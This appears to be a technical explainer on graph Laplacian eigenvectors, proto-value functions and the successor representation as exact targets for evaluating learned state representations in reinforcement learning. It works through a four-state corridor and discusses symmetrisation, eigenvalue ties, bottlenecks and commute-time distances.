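# Laplacian eigenvectors and proto-value functions as ground truth for learned state representations

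## States, transitions and the eigenvectors of an environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward which actions to take. In all but the smallest environments, the agent needs a compact internal description of its situation, called a representation. In most current systems, a neural network learns this representation as a list of numbers, which is hard to interpret. For example, two places on opposite sides of a wall may be a metre apart on the map but forty steps apart on foot, and it is hard to tell by looking at the numbers which kind of distance the network has learned.

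Anyone who knows the probability of every move in a small environment can compute the eigenvectors of its graph Laplacian exactly and compare them with a network's learned representation. These eigenvectors are functions over the states that describe how the states connect. Researchers also call the smoothest of them proto-value functions, and in the simplest environments they coincide with the eigenvectors of the successor representation. A corridor of four states is enough to define all of these exactly.

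### The use of a known answer

People who study the insides of neural networks seldom have a known answer to check their findings against. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what computations a trained network performs), reports that evaluation remains hard because the field lacks accepted standards, and suggests toy models with known mechanisms as one way forward. Methods for explaining a model's individual outputs often disagree with one another. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) observes that there is usually no true explanation to compare them with, and constructs artificial ones for images, tables and time series.

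*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that grading an automated interpretability system by whether it reproduces earlier analyses can hide memorisation, and that those analyses may be subjective or incomplete. The eigenvectors of a small environment avoid the second problem because they follow from the transition probabilities by linear algebra. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim that a representation matches the eigenvectors meets the first two criteria, since it can turn out false and another laboratory can repeat the comparison. Whether a match predicts anything about the agent's behaviour has to be tested empirically.

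### A corridor of four states

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, the agent's rule for acting, gives the probability of each action in each state.

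Suppose an agent can move left or right along a row of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Its policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Once the policy is fixed, a single table, the transition matrix P, fully describes how the agent moves.

| P: from | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
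| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to 1. The table is also symmetric, so the agent is as likely to go from state 2 to state 3 as from 3 to 2. If a function f assigns a number to each state, then multiplying f by P gives, for each state, the expected value of f one step later. Multiplying by P twice gives the expected value two steps later, and so on.

The agent now receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends in state 4. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, and the value function V gives the expected return from each state under the policy. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γPV, where R lists the reward in each state. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere).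 With γ = 0.9, the values of states 1 to 4 are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97.

A real agent does not usually know P, so it has to estimate V from experience. Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to do so. After each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent moves its estimate for s a small fraction η of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

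Suppose all estimates start at zero and η is 0.1. The first time the agent leaves state 4, the estimate for state 4 rises to 0.1. The next time it steps from 3 to 4, the estimate for state 3 rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, although state 3 has no reward. Estimates spread backwards along the routes the agent travels, which is why a value function tends to follow the layout of the environment. *Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) describes value functions as the result of rewards diffusing through the state space.

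### The Laplacian and its eigenvectors

The graph Laplacian describes an environment's layout separately from its rewards. Each state is a point, and two points are connected if the agent can move between them in one step. The matrix W holds the weights of these connections, and the diagonal matrix D holds the total weight at each state. The Laplacian is L = D − W. In the corridor, the natural weights are the probabilities in P. Each row of P sums to 1, so D is the identity matrix and L = I − P. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) gives the same formula as the typical choice when P is symmetric. If some moves only go one way, researchers first have to make the matrix symmetric, which they can do in more than one way.

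| L = I − P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Multiplying a function f by L gives, at each state, the difference between f there and its expected value one step later. Most functions change shape when multiplied by L. An eigenvector is a nonzero function that L only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The corridor has four eigenvectors.

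| Eigenvector | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Eigenvalue of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u2 | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 | 0.293 |
| u3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| u4 | 0.271 | −0.653 | 0.653 | −0.271 | 1.707 |

One entry is easy to check by hand. From state 1 the agent stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability, so the expected value of u2 after one step is (0.653 + 0.271)/2 = 0.462. The drop from 0.653 is 0.191, which equals 0.293 × 0.653. The other three states give the same factor of 0.293.

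For a corridor of any length N, the eigenvectors of L are cosine waves. *Discrete Cosine Transformation*, a mathematical note, gives them for a matrix that is exactly twice L and so has the same eigenvectors. With j and k both counted from 0, the k-th wave has the entry cos((j + ½)kπ/N) at state j. Halving the note's eigenvalues gives 1 − cos(kπ/N) for L. The first eigenvector, u1, is the flat wave with k = 0, u2 is half a wave stretched over the whole corridor, and the later ones oscillate faster.

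The eigenvalue measures how much an eigenvector ripples. For an eigenvector of unit length (one whose squared entries sum to 1), it is the sum, over all connections, of the connection's weight times the squared difference between the values at its two ends. In u2, the squared differences between neighbours are 0.146, 0.293 and 0.146, and every weight is 1/2, so the eigenvalue is 0.293. Mahadevan and Maggioni therefore call the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues the "smoothest". They are smooth along connections, so two cells on either side of a wall can have very different values without adding to the sum, because no connection joins them.

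Since u1 is constant across states, u2 is the first informative eigenvector. It falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, so its value at a state can serve as a position. A program given only the table P, with the states in scrambled order, could recover their order by computing u2 and sorting the states by their values. These positions are slightly distorted, with a larger gap between the middle two states (0.541) than between either end state and its neighbour (0.383). Which end is positive is arbitrary, because flipping every sign in u2 gives an equally valid eigenvector.

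Each eigenvalue also determines how the expected value of its eigenvector changes over time during the random walk. One step multiplies the expected value of u2 by 1 − 0.293 = 0.707, and two steps halve it. An agent that starts at the left end will therefore, on average, still be somewhat to the left after several steps. The expected value of u3, which separates the ends from the middle, is zero after a single step. The smoothest eigenvectors describe the information about the agent's position that the random walk takes longest to erase.

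The Laplacian representation of a state is the list of that state's entries in the d smoothest eigenvectors. With d = 3, state 1 becomes (0.5, 0.653, 0.5) and state 4 becomes (0.5, −0.653, 0.5). Conventions differ on whether to include the constant eigenvector. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) discards it and numbers the eigenvectors from zero, so its u1 is u2 in the table above.

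### The successor representation

Another line of work starts from prediction. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should generalise more between states whose successors are more similar, and that its representation should reflect this. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, use a walled grid to illustrate this. An agent at A can reach B much sooner than C, although C is nearer in a straight line, so a representation built from successors places A closer to B than to C.

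The successor representation (SR) gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted number of visits to every state, counting the start as a visit. The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, so the SR is the sum I + γP + γ²P² + … , a geometric series equal to (I − γP)⁻¹. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the row for state 1 is 3.97, 2.63, 1.87, 1.53. These entries sum to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at every step.

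The same inverse matrix appeared in the formula for the value function, so V is the SR multiplied by R. If the reward moves to another state, the agent can keep its SR and redo only this multiplication. It can also learn the SR without knowing P, by using temporal-difference learning and replacing the reward with 1 when it is in a given state and 0 otherwise.

### Why the two share their eigenvectors

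Suppose that u is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, so that Pu = λu. Subtracting from u gives the first result:

Lu = (I − P)u = (1 − λ)u

So u is an eigenvector of L as well, with eigenvalue 1 − λ. For the SR, apply P repeatedly. Each application multiplies u by another factor of λ, so t applications multiply it by λ to the power t, and the series becomes a series of ordinary numbers:

(I + γP + γ²P² + …)u = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …)u = u/(1 − γλ)

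So u is also an eigenvector of the SR, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ). *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) uses this factor to avoid learning successor predictions. Once the eigenvectors have been found, the long-run prediction for each one is the eigenvector times a known constant.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of L | Eigenvalue of the SR (γ = 0.9) |
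|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| u2 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 2.75 |
| u3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u4 | −0.707 | 1.707 | 0.61 |

As λ falls, the eigenvalue of L rises and that of the SR falls. The smoothest eigenvectors therefore have the smallest eigenvalues in the Laplacian and the largest in the SR, so the order of importance is the same in both. The discount factor affects only the last column. With γ = 0.5, the entries in that column would be much closer together (2, 1.55, 1 and 0.74), but the four eigenvectors would stay the same.

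The two lines of algebra hold whether or not P is symmetric. Symmetry guarantees that the eigenvalues are real, so they can be ordered, and that there is a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Without symmetry, the eigenvalues may be complex, and "the smoothest" no longer has a plain meaning.

### Where the idea came from

Proto-value functions were originally a tool for agents and only later became ground truth for learned representations. In *Proto-Value Functions*, Mahadevan (2005) objected that existing methods tied value functions to one task's rewards and left a human designer to choose the basis functions used to approximate them. He proposed deriving the basis functions from the topology of the state space, using the smoothest eigenvectors of its Laplacian. One of his examples was a chain of 50 states, a longer version of the corridor. In another, a three-room grid of 1,260 states,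 a weighted sum of only ten proto-value functions approximated the optimal value function reasonably well.

Mahadevan and Maggioni explained why so few eigenvectors can suffice. If the rewards are written as a weighted sum of eigenvectors, the value function is the same sum with each weight multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ), which magnifies the smooth components most. In the corridor with its reward in state 4, u1 and u2 alone give values of 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, compared with the true values of 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. Mahadevan and Maggioni's main illustration was a grid of two rooms joined by a door, with 57 accessible states, where the second eigenvector is negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other. Proto-value functions never came into wide use as building blocks for value functions.

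The link to Dayan's work appeared in print later, in 2014, when Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman were modelling how the brain represents space. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, they pointed out that the SR of a random walk and the normalised Laplacian (a version rescaled by the number of connections at each state) have the same eigenvectors up to a scaling. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, credit them with the first explicit discussion of this link and prove it line by line for a uniform random policy. Their formula converts an SR eigenvalue μ into the Laplacian eigenvalue 1 − (1 − 1/μ)/γ, which gives the corridor's 0.293 when μ = 2.75 and γ = 0.9. They also argue for working from the SR when an agent has to estimate everything from samples, because the largest eigenvalues of a noisy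 matrix are easier to estimate reliably than the smallest.

Computing the eigenvectors exactly becomes impractical in large environments because the work grows with the cube of the number of states. In *The Laplacian in RL*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018) presented a scalable method for approximating them from an agent's experience, and researchers then used small environments to test whether such approximations were right. Gomez and colleagues noticed that researchers had been choosing the settings of one such training method by comparing its output with the true eigenvectors, and that the best settings differed from one environment to the next. The tuning therefore depended on the true eigenvectors, which are unavailable in the large environments the method was meant for.

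## Which eigenvectors count as the right answer

Linear algebra gives the eigenvectors of a matrix exactly, but a researcher has to choose the matrix first. In the four-state corridor the choice was easy, because the agent moved left and right equally often and P was symmetric. In other environments, the researcher has to choose a policy, a way of making P symmetric, and a set of nodes for the graph. Even after those choices, some environments have many equally correct sets of eigenvectors.

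### The policy

P describes how one policy moves through the environment, so a different policy in the same corridor gives different eigenvectors. Suppose the agent steps right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. The second eigenvalue of P falls from 0.71 to 0.57, and the second eigenvector, scaled to unit length, changes from (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) to (0.906, 0.414, 0.066, −0.057). Sorting the states by these values still recovers their order, but states 1 and 2 are now four times as far apart as states 3 and 4, while under the even policy the two gaps were equal.

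Wu and colleagues define the Laplacian for a fixed policy and its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The usual choice is a policy that picks every action with equal probability. The resulting Laplacian's eigenvectors describe the environment rather than any particular agent's behavior, which is convenient for a ground truth, but a trained agent gathers experience much less evenly.

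Côté-Gauthier and colleagues measured how the choice of policy behind the eigenvectors affects reward. Their agent built a graph from its own moves in a walled grid of 84 free cells while it learned to reach a goal. In one version, each connection's weight was the number of times the agent had made that move, so the eigenvectors were those of its average policy during training, which favored routes to the goal. In the other, each move the agent had made at least once got a weight of 1, which recovers the uniform random walk regardless of how often the agent visited each cell. The agent earned more reward with the second version.

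"The random walk" is ambiguous. *Learning Representation and Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Mahadevan, 2009) lists several Laplacians for a graph with symmetric weights, including D − W and the random-walk form I − D⁻¹W. If the corridor's three links all have weight 1, D − W has the same eigenvectors as in the previous section. The random-walk form describes an agent that never bumps into a wall, since from state 1 it always moves to state 2. Its second eigenvector is (0.632, 0.316, −0.316, −0.632), which is close but not equal to that of D − W.

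Another choice is how many steps each transition covers. Wu and colleagues note that their definition also works with multi-step transitions, which worked better for them in reinforcement learning tasks. For a symmetric P, using multi-step transitions doesn't change the eigenvectors but can change their order. If the corridor's graph recorded only two-step moves, the eigenvalues of P would be squared, and u4, the most jagged eigenvector, would tie with u2 at 0.5.

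### Transitions that are not symmetric

The right-leaning policy makes P asymmetric, because the agent goes from state 2 to state 3 with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. The eigenvectors stay real if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent makes each move as often as the opposite move. The right-leaning corridor is reversible. The agent spends 1/85, 4/85, 16/85 and 64/85 of its time in the four states, so leftward steps are less likely but start from states it occupies more often, and it makes each move equally often in both directions. A ring of four states in which the agent always moves clockwise is not reversible, and two of its eigenvalues are imaginary.

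The standard remedy is to average the process with its own reversal. Write φ for the stationary distribution, Φ for the diagonal matrix with φ on its diagonal, and Pᵀ for P with rows and columns exchanged. For an agent now in state s, the probability that it came from s′ is φ(s′)P(s′, s)/φ(s). These backward probabilities form the matrix Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, define the Laplacian as

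L = I − (P + Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ)/2

This matrix is not symmetric in general, but its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors are orthogonal when the inner product weights each state by φ. In the right-leaning corridor, the backward transition probabilities equal the forward ones, so L is again I − P.

An older form comes from Chung (2005), in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*, who extended the Laplacian to graphs with one-way connections:

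𝓛 = I − (Φ^½PΦ^−½ + Φ^−½PᵀΦ^½)/2

This form of the Laplacian is symmetric in the ordinary sense, which makes it easier to compute with. It has the same eigenvalues as L, but each eigenvector's entry at state s is multiplied by √φ(s). The first eigenvector is therefore no longer constant; in the right-leaning corridor it is (0.108, 0.217, 0.434, 0.868). Côté-Gauthier and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of this form and then divide each entry by √φ(s).

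The simplest option is to leave out φ and average P with its transpose, which gives L = I − (P + Pᵀ)/2. The table shows the second eigenvector under each choice, scaled to unit length.

| Policy and matrix | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even policy, I − P | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 | 0.293 |
| Right-leaning, Giorgi and colleagues' form | 0.906 | 0.414 | 0.066 | −0.057 | 0.434 |
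| Right-leaning, Chung's form | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.199 | −0.339 | 0.434 |
| Right-leaning, average of P and Pᵀ | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.126 | −0.435 | 0.345 |

The last row uses the average of P and Pᵀ. Giorgi and colleagues point out that this average gives a Laplacian only if the columns of P sum to 1 as well as the rows, which makes the stationary distribution uniform. In the right-leaning corridor, the rows of the average sum to 0.7, 1, 1 and 1.3. The smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is −0.109 instead of 0, and its eigenvector rises almost fivefold from left to right.

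Giorgi and colleagues found this expression in the main text of the paper by Gomez and colleagues, and a different faulty one, I − (PΦ⁻¹ + Φ⁻¹Pᵀ)/2, in a 2023 paper by Touati, Rapin and Ollivier. They trace both to the way Wu and colleagues wrote the original definition. Wu and colleagues define the connection between states u and v as the average of P(u, v)/φ(v) and P(v, u)/φ(u), for use in sums that weight each state by φ. Readers who treat these values as ordinary matrix entries leave out the weights. In the right-leaning corridor, the first row would then be 17, 17, 0, 0, which sums to 34 instead of 1. Restoring the missing weights of 1/85 and 4/85 gives the correct row, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0.

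The slips probably did little harm. Both papers deal mainly with symmetric cases, where all these expressions lead to the same eigenvectors, and Gomez and colleagues give a correct general formula in their appendix. Giorgi and colleagues also show that the usual training methods recover the right eigenvectors whichever formula a paper prints, because they learn from samples of the agent's moves, and the sampling supplies the weights. But someone who uses the faulty formula to compute the "exact" eigenvectors of an asymmetric policy will mark a correct network as wrong.

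Even the correct symmetrisation erases the direction of travel, because it averages a process with its reversal. In the clockwise ring, the agent needs three steps to reach the state just behind it, yet the symmetrised Laplacian is the same as for an agent that moves either way with equal probability. The successor representation of the real policy also no longer shares its eigenvectors with L in general. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe their predictions from L as exact for the symmetrised walk and approximate for the policy itself.

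All of these forms except the plain average also need a stationary distribution that is positive everywhere, but a graph built from limited experience may contain places the agent can enter but not leave. Mahadevan solves this by letting the walk occasionally jump to a random state, which adds a jump probability to the list of choices.

### Signs, ties and near-ties

Even after the matrix is chosen, the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary. This is easy to handle when scoring a representation but can cause trouble in an agent. One of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues' agents recomputed its eigenvectors every 1,000 steps and kept the reward weights it had learned for them. A flipped sign would have reversed the effect of that eigenvector's weight, so the agent matched each new sign to the old one.

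A tie between eigenvalues leaves much more freedom. Suppose an agent in an open room of 4 × 4 cells moves up, down, left or right with equal probability and stays put when it hits a wall. Mahadevan gives the general rule that the eigenvalues of a grid are sums of the eigenvalues of its two sides. Here half of the moves are horizontal and half are vertical, so each side contributes half of the corridor's eigenvalue. The half-wave running from left to right therefore has the eigenvalue 0.293/2 = 0.146, and so does the half-wave running from top to bottom. Every weighted sum of these two functions also satisfies Lu = 0.146u, so a half-wave along the diagonal, or at any other angle, is just as correct. Which pair an eigenvector routine returns depends on the details of its arithmetic.

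Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had to assume distinct eigenvalues to prove that the training objective in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* has a single solution, up to sign. They checked this assumption in their two grid environments by plotting the smallest eigenvalues.

A tie causes the most trouble when the cut-off for the list of eigenvectors splits it. If a representation of the square room keeps u1 and only one of the tied pair, one laboratory may keep the left-right wave and another the top-bottom wave. Both have minimised the same objective, yet their subspaces are as far apart as the distance measure allows. Giorgi and colleagues obtain a guarantee for this case by counting only the eigenvectors below the tie. They also cite a proof that in large random graphs the gap at the cut-off is nonzero with high probability.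 This proof offers little reassurance for gridworlds, which people tend to draw with square rooms and symmetrical walls.

Near-ties are a problem as soon as the transitions are estimated from samples. Suppose two eigenvectors have eigenvalues λ and λ + g, and sampling error adds a small term e that mixes them. Written in terms of these two eigenvectors, the estimated Laplacian is the 2 × 2 matrix with λ and λ + g on the diagonal and e in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are the true ones turned by an angle θ, where

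tan 2θ = 2e/g

The eigenvectors turn by about 6 degrees if e is a tenth of the gap, and by 32 degrees if e equals the gap. As the gap shrinks to zero, the angle approaches 45 degrees, however small e is.

Chandler Davis and William Kahan published the general theory of such rotations in 1970. A convenient version of their result applies to any symmetric matrix and any symmetric error E. If g is the distance from an eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour, and ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a vector of unit length, then the angle between the true and the estimated eigenvector satisfies

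sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g

In a 4 × 5 open room, u2 and u3 have eigenvalues 0.095 and 0.146, and the bound allows an error of size 0.0005 to turn u2 by about 1 degree. In a 15 × 16 open room, the eigenvalues are 0.0096 and 0.0109, and the bound allows the same error to turn u2 by 49 degrees. The error can tilt the larger room's subspace of u1, u2 and u3 by no more than 6 degrees, because the next eigenvalue, 0.0205, is much further away. In that room, a network that reproduces this subspace but not u2 itself may have learned everything the data determine, which is one argument for scores that don't penalize rotation within the subspace.

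Giorgi and colleagues prove a related bound for training error. If the summed ripple of k learned vectors exceeds the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues by ε, then the distance between the learned and true subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than √(2ε/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)), where λₖ₊₁ − λₖ is the eigenvalue gap at the cut-off. They use this result to bound the error of value functions built from the learned vectors. The subspace bound does not limit how the vectors may be mixed inside the subspace.

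### States or state-action pairs

An agent that chooses among actions often needs a value for each action in each state, so Côté-Gauthier and colleagues argue that the graph's nodes should be state-action pairs rather than states. Their grid of 84 cells and four actions becomes a graph of 336 nodes, in which each pair links to every pair available in the next state.

Their argument concerns what a small set of eigenvectors can express. Multiplying an eigenvector of P by P only rescales it, so predictions under the random policy stay in the subspace those eigenvectors span. But the value of an action depends on that action's own transition matrix. P is the average of these matrices over all actions, and it can preserve a subspace that the individual matrices do not. Near a wall, for example, going right and then up may lead to a different place than going up and then right. When the order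 matters, the two actions' matrices cannot share a full set of eigenvectors.

They also describe a cruder failure that can occur when an agent uses eigenvectors over states and learns separate reward weights for each action. If walls block two sides of the goal, the agent can never enter it using two of the four actions. Those actions never earn a reward, so their weights remain zero and the agent values them at zero everywhere, even where they are the right move.

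In the corridor with the even policy, the second eigenvector over state-action pairs, after symmetrisation, is proportional to the value of u2 at the current state plus its value at the next state. For state 2, this sum is 0.271 + 0.653 = 0.924 for moving left and 0.271 − 0.271 = 0 for moving right. A network that outputs one vector per state cannot reproduce both numbers, so its natural target is the eigenvectors over states. For a network that also receives the action, the eigenvectors over pairs are an equally legitimate target.

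### Continuous spaces

A robot in a room can stand at infinitely many points, so there is no finite matrix to decompose. The eigenvectors become eigenfunctions, and outside a few simple shapes nobody can write them down exactly. Wang and colleagues used two such environments, and what they call the ground truth there is itself an approximation by finite differences. The method covers the room with a grid of spacing h and replaces the continuous Laplace operator, which adds up the curvature of a function in each direction, with a calculation on five points. With a minus sign in front, so that the eigenvalues are positive, it is

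[4f(x, y) − f(x + h, y) − f(x − h, y) − f(x, y + h) − f(x, y − h)]/h²

Apart from the factor 1/h², this is the graph Laplacian of a grid with links of weight 1, so the "exact" eigenvectors for a continuous room are the exact eigenvectors for a gridworld laid over it.

The error is easy to calculate for a corridor of length 1, whose eigenfunctions are the cosines cos(kπx), with eigenvalues k²π². With four cells, the first informative eigenvalue comes out as 9.37, against a true value of 9.87, and the third as 54.6, against 88.8. With 100 cells, the error in the first falls below 0.01%. Eigenfunctions that oscillate more therefore need more cells for the same accuracy. In this corridor the eigenvectors match the cosines at the centre of every cell, but there is no such exact match in a maze with inner corners.

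The five-point formula also assumes that the agent is equally likely to move in any direction, like a diffusing particle. An agent with momentum or long strides violates this assumption, so a mismatch between its network and the finite-difference target may come from the assumption, the grid or the network.

Mahadevan instead builds a graph from the agent's own experience, collecting states from a random walk and linking each one to its nearest neighbours. The Nyström method extends the graph's eigenvectors to a new state by taking a weighted sum of the values at nearby sampled states and dividing by 1 minus the eigenvalue. Mahadevan applied this to an inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent must keep upright, and found that roughly a tenth of the samples needed to learn a good policy were enough to build the eigenvectors. This target reflects the region the agent can reach, but it depends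 on the sample and on the rule for deciding which states are neighbours.

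## What the eigenvectors say about an environment, and what they leave out

Even a network that matches the exact eigenvectors perfectly may have learned only as much geometry as they contain. The eigenvectors have a firm mathematical link to bottlenecks, but they give distances only after rescaling and contain no information about reward.

### Smoothness

For any function x over the states, xᵀLx measures how much x changes between neighboring states, just as an eigenvalue does for its eigenvector. Giorgi and colleagues cite the Courant-Fischer theorem, a standard result that no set of k orthonormal functions has a smaller total xᵀLx than the k smoothest eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are therefore the best choice for a designer who wants k such functions that change as little as possible wherever the agent can step.

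Value functions tend to be smooth in the same sense. Subtracting a function's mean and dividing xᵀLx by the squared length of what remains gives a score that can be compared across functions of different sizes, with lower scores for smoother functions. In the corridor, a reward in state 4 alone scores 0.67. Its value function scores 0.47 with γ = 0.5 and 0.35 with γ = 0.9, which is not far above the minimum of 0.29, attained by u2. Mahadevan and Maggioni warn that value functions can be quite jagged when the discount factor is low, because rewards then have little effect on the values of other states.

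### Bottlenecks

An agent moves at random through an open room of 4 × 8 cells, choosing each of the four directions with equal probability. The eigenvalue of u2, written λ₂, is 0.038. Adding a wall across the middle, with one opening in one of the two central rows, lowers λ₂ to 0.0155, although the room still has 32 cells. The expected value of u2 then takes about 44 steps to halve, compared with 18 before, because the agent seldom passes through the opening.

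The Cheeger constant h measures bottlenecks directly. Divide the states into two groups, add up the weights of the links between them, and divide by the total weight of the smaller group. The constant is the lowest ratio that any division achieves. Here the best division runs through the door, which has weight 1/4, and each room has a total weight of 16, so h = 1/64, or 0.016. Mahadevan and Maggioni quote Chung's theorem that, for the normalised Laplacian,

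h²/2 < λ₂ ≤ 2h

A very small λ₂ therefore guarantees a sparse cut somewhere, and a sparse cut guarantees a small λ₂. For the two rooms, the limits on λ₂ are far apart, at 0.0001 and 0.031. Giorgi and colleagues print the upper limit as h instead of 2h, but that fails for the four-state corridor, where h = 0.25 and λ₂ = 0.293.

A small λ₂ can result from a doorway or from the size of a room. The open 15 × 16 room of the previous section has a λ₂ of 0.0096, lower than that of the two small rooms, because it takes so long to cross. The eigenvector u2 distinguishes the two cases, since it changes gradually across the open room, while in the two small rooms much of the change happens at the door.

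Later eigenvalues describe finer divisions. In Mahadevan and Maggioni's two-room grid, for example, u2 separates the rooms and the third eigenvector varies within only one of them. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected parts. Giorgi and colleagues also note that a large gap between λₖ and λₖ₊₁ indicates that the environment divides naturally into k regions rather than k + 1.

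The eigenvectors also reflect symmetry. Mahadevan and Maggioni show that if rearranging the states leaves all the weights unchanged, the same rearrangement turns every eigenvector into an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Reversing the corridor flips the sign of u2 and leaves u3 unchanged. Turning a square room by 90 degrees turns the left-right wave into the top-bottom wave, so the two must have the same eigenvalue.

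### Distance

*Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) showed that two states can have similar Laplacian representations even when the agent can't get from one to the other quickly. Earlier researchers had assumed otherwise. The problem occurs even in the corridor.

| States | Squared distance, u2 and u3 unscaled | All eigenvectors, unscaled | All eigenvectors, scaled | Round trip (steps) |
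|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.15 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.85 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.71 | 2 | 6 | 24 |

With u2 and u3 unscaled, state 4 is closer to state 1 than state 3 is, although the agent has to pass through state 3 to get from 1 to 4. Adding the last eigenvector makes every pair of states equally far apart. This happens in any environment with a symmetric P, because a full set of orthonormal eigenvectors forms a square matrix whose rows, one for each state, are also orthonormal, and two perpendicular vectors of length 1 always have a squared distance of 2.

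Wang and colleagues' remedy is to divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, leaving out the constant u1:

φ(s) = (u2(s)/√λ₂, u3(s)/√λ₃, …, u_d(s)/√λ_d)

If d includes every eigenvector, the squared distance between two states multiplied by the graph's total weight equals the commute time, which is the expected number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to the other and back. The corridor's total weight is 4, so squared distances of 2 and 6 correspond to average round trips of 8 and 24 steps. The 8-step trip is between states 1 and 2. The agent moves right from state 1 with probability 1/2, so it takes 2 steps on average to reach state 2. The return takes 6 on average because the agent often wanders right first.

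Wang and colleagues also show that the scaled representation agrees, up to a constant factor, with classic multidimensional scaling, a method for drawing a map from a table of dissimilarities. Here the squared dissimilarities are the commute times. The unscaled version is designed only to keep neighbouring states close together.

Wang and colleagues tested the scaled and unscaled distances in two gridworld mazes, with 391 and 611 states, and two continuous mazes, using d = 10. Neural networks learned the eigenvectors from random moves, and the eigenvalues came from the average squared change in each learned eigenvector over one move. Along sample routes to a goal, the unscaled distance sometimes rose as the agent got closer, while the scaled distance fell at every step. Agents that received the scaled distance as an extra reward reached the same performance in fewer than half the steps. Substituting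 the exact eigenvectors for the learned ones hardly helped the unscaled version, so its weakness came from the target rather than the training. The scaled version was also better at finding bottleneck states, which they identified by adding up each state's distances to all others.

A score that compares eigenvectors one at a time and ignores their lengths cannot detect this difference. Two networks could both get a perfect score and still differ in which states they place close together.

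Even the scaled distance can differ from the length of the shortest route. *Developments in the Theory of Randomized Shortest Paths* (2012), part of a literature that treats a graph as an electrical circuit, explains that the commute time between two points is proportional to the resistance between them. Each of the corridor's links acts as a resistor of 2 ohms, so the resistance between its ends is 6 ohms, which matches the squared distance in the table. If a new link joined the two ends into a ring, the resistance between neighbours would fall from 2 to 1.5 ohms, though they would still be one step apart. The second route around the ring lowers the resistance even though an agent taking the shortest route between neighbours would not use it.

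The problem can be severe in very large graphs. In *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, von Luxburg and Radl (2010) prove that for several families of random graphs the commute time, divided by the graph's total weight, converges to 1/d_u + 1/d_v, where d_u and d_v are the numbers of links at the two states. The limit depends only on these link counts, not on what lies between the states. *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) says this convergence occurs in very dense graphs and describes the sparser case as poorly understood. Gridworlds are sparse because each cell has at most four neighbours.

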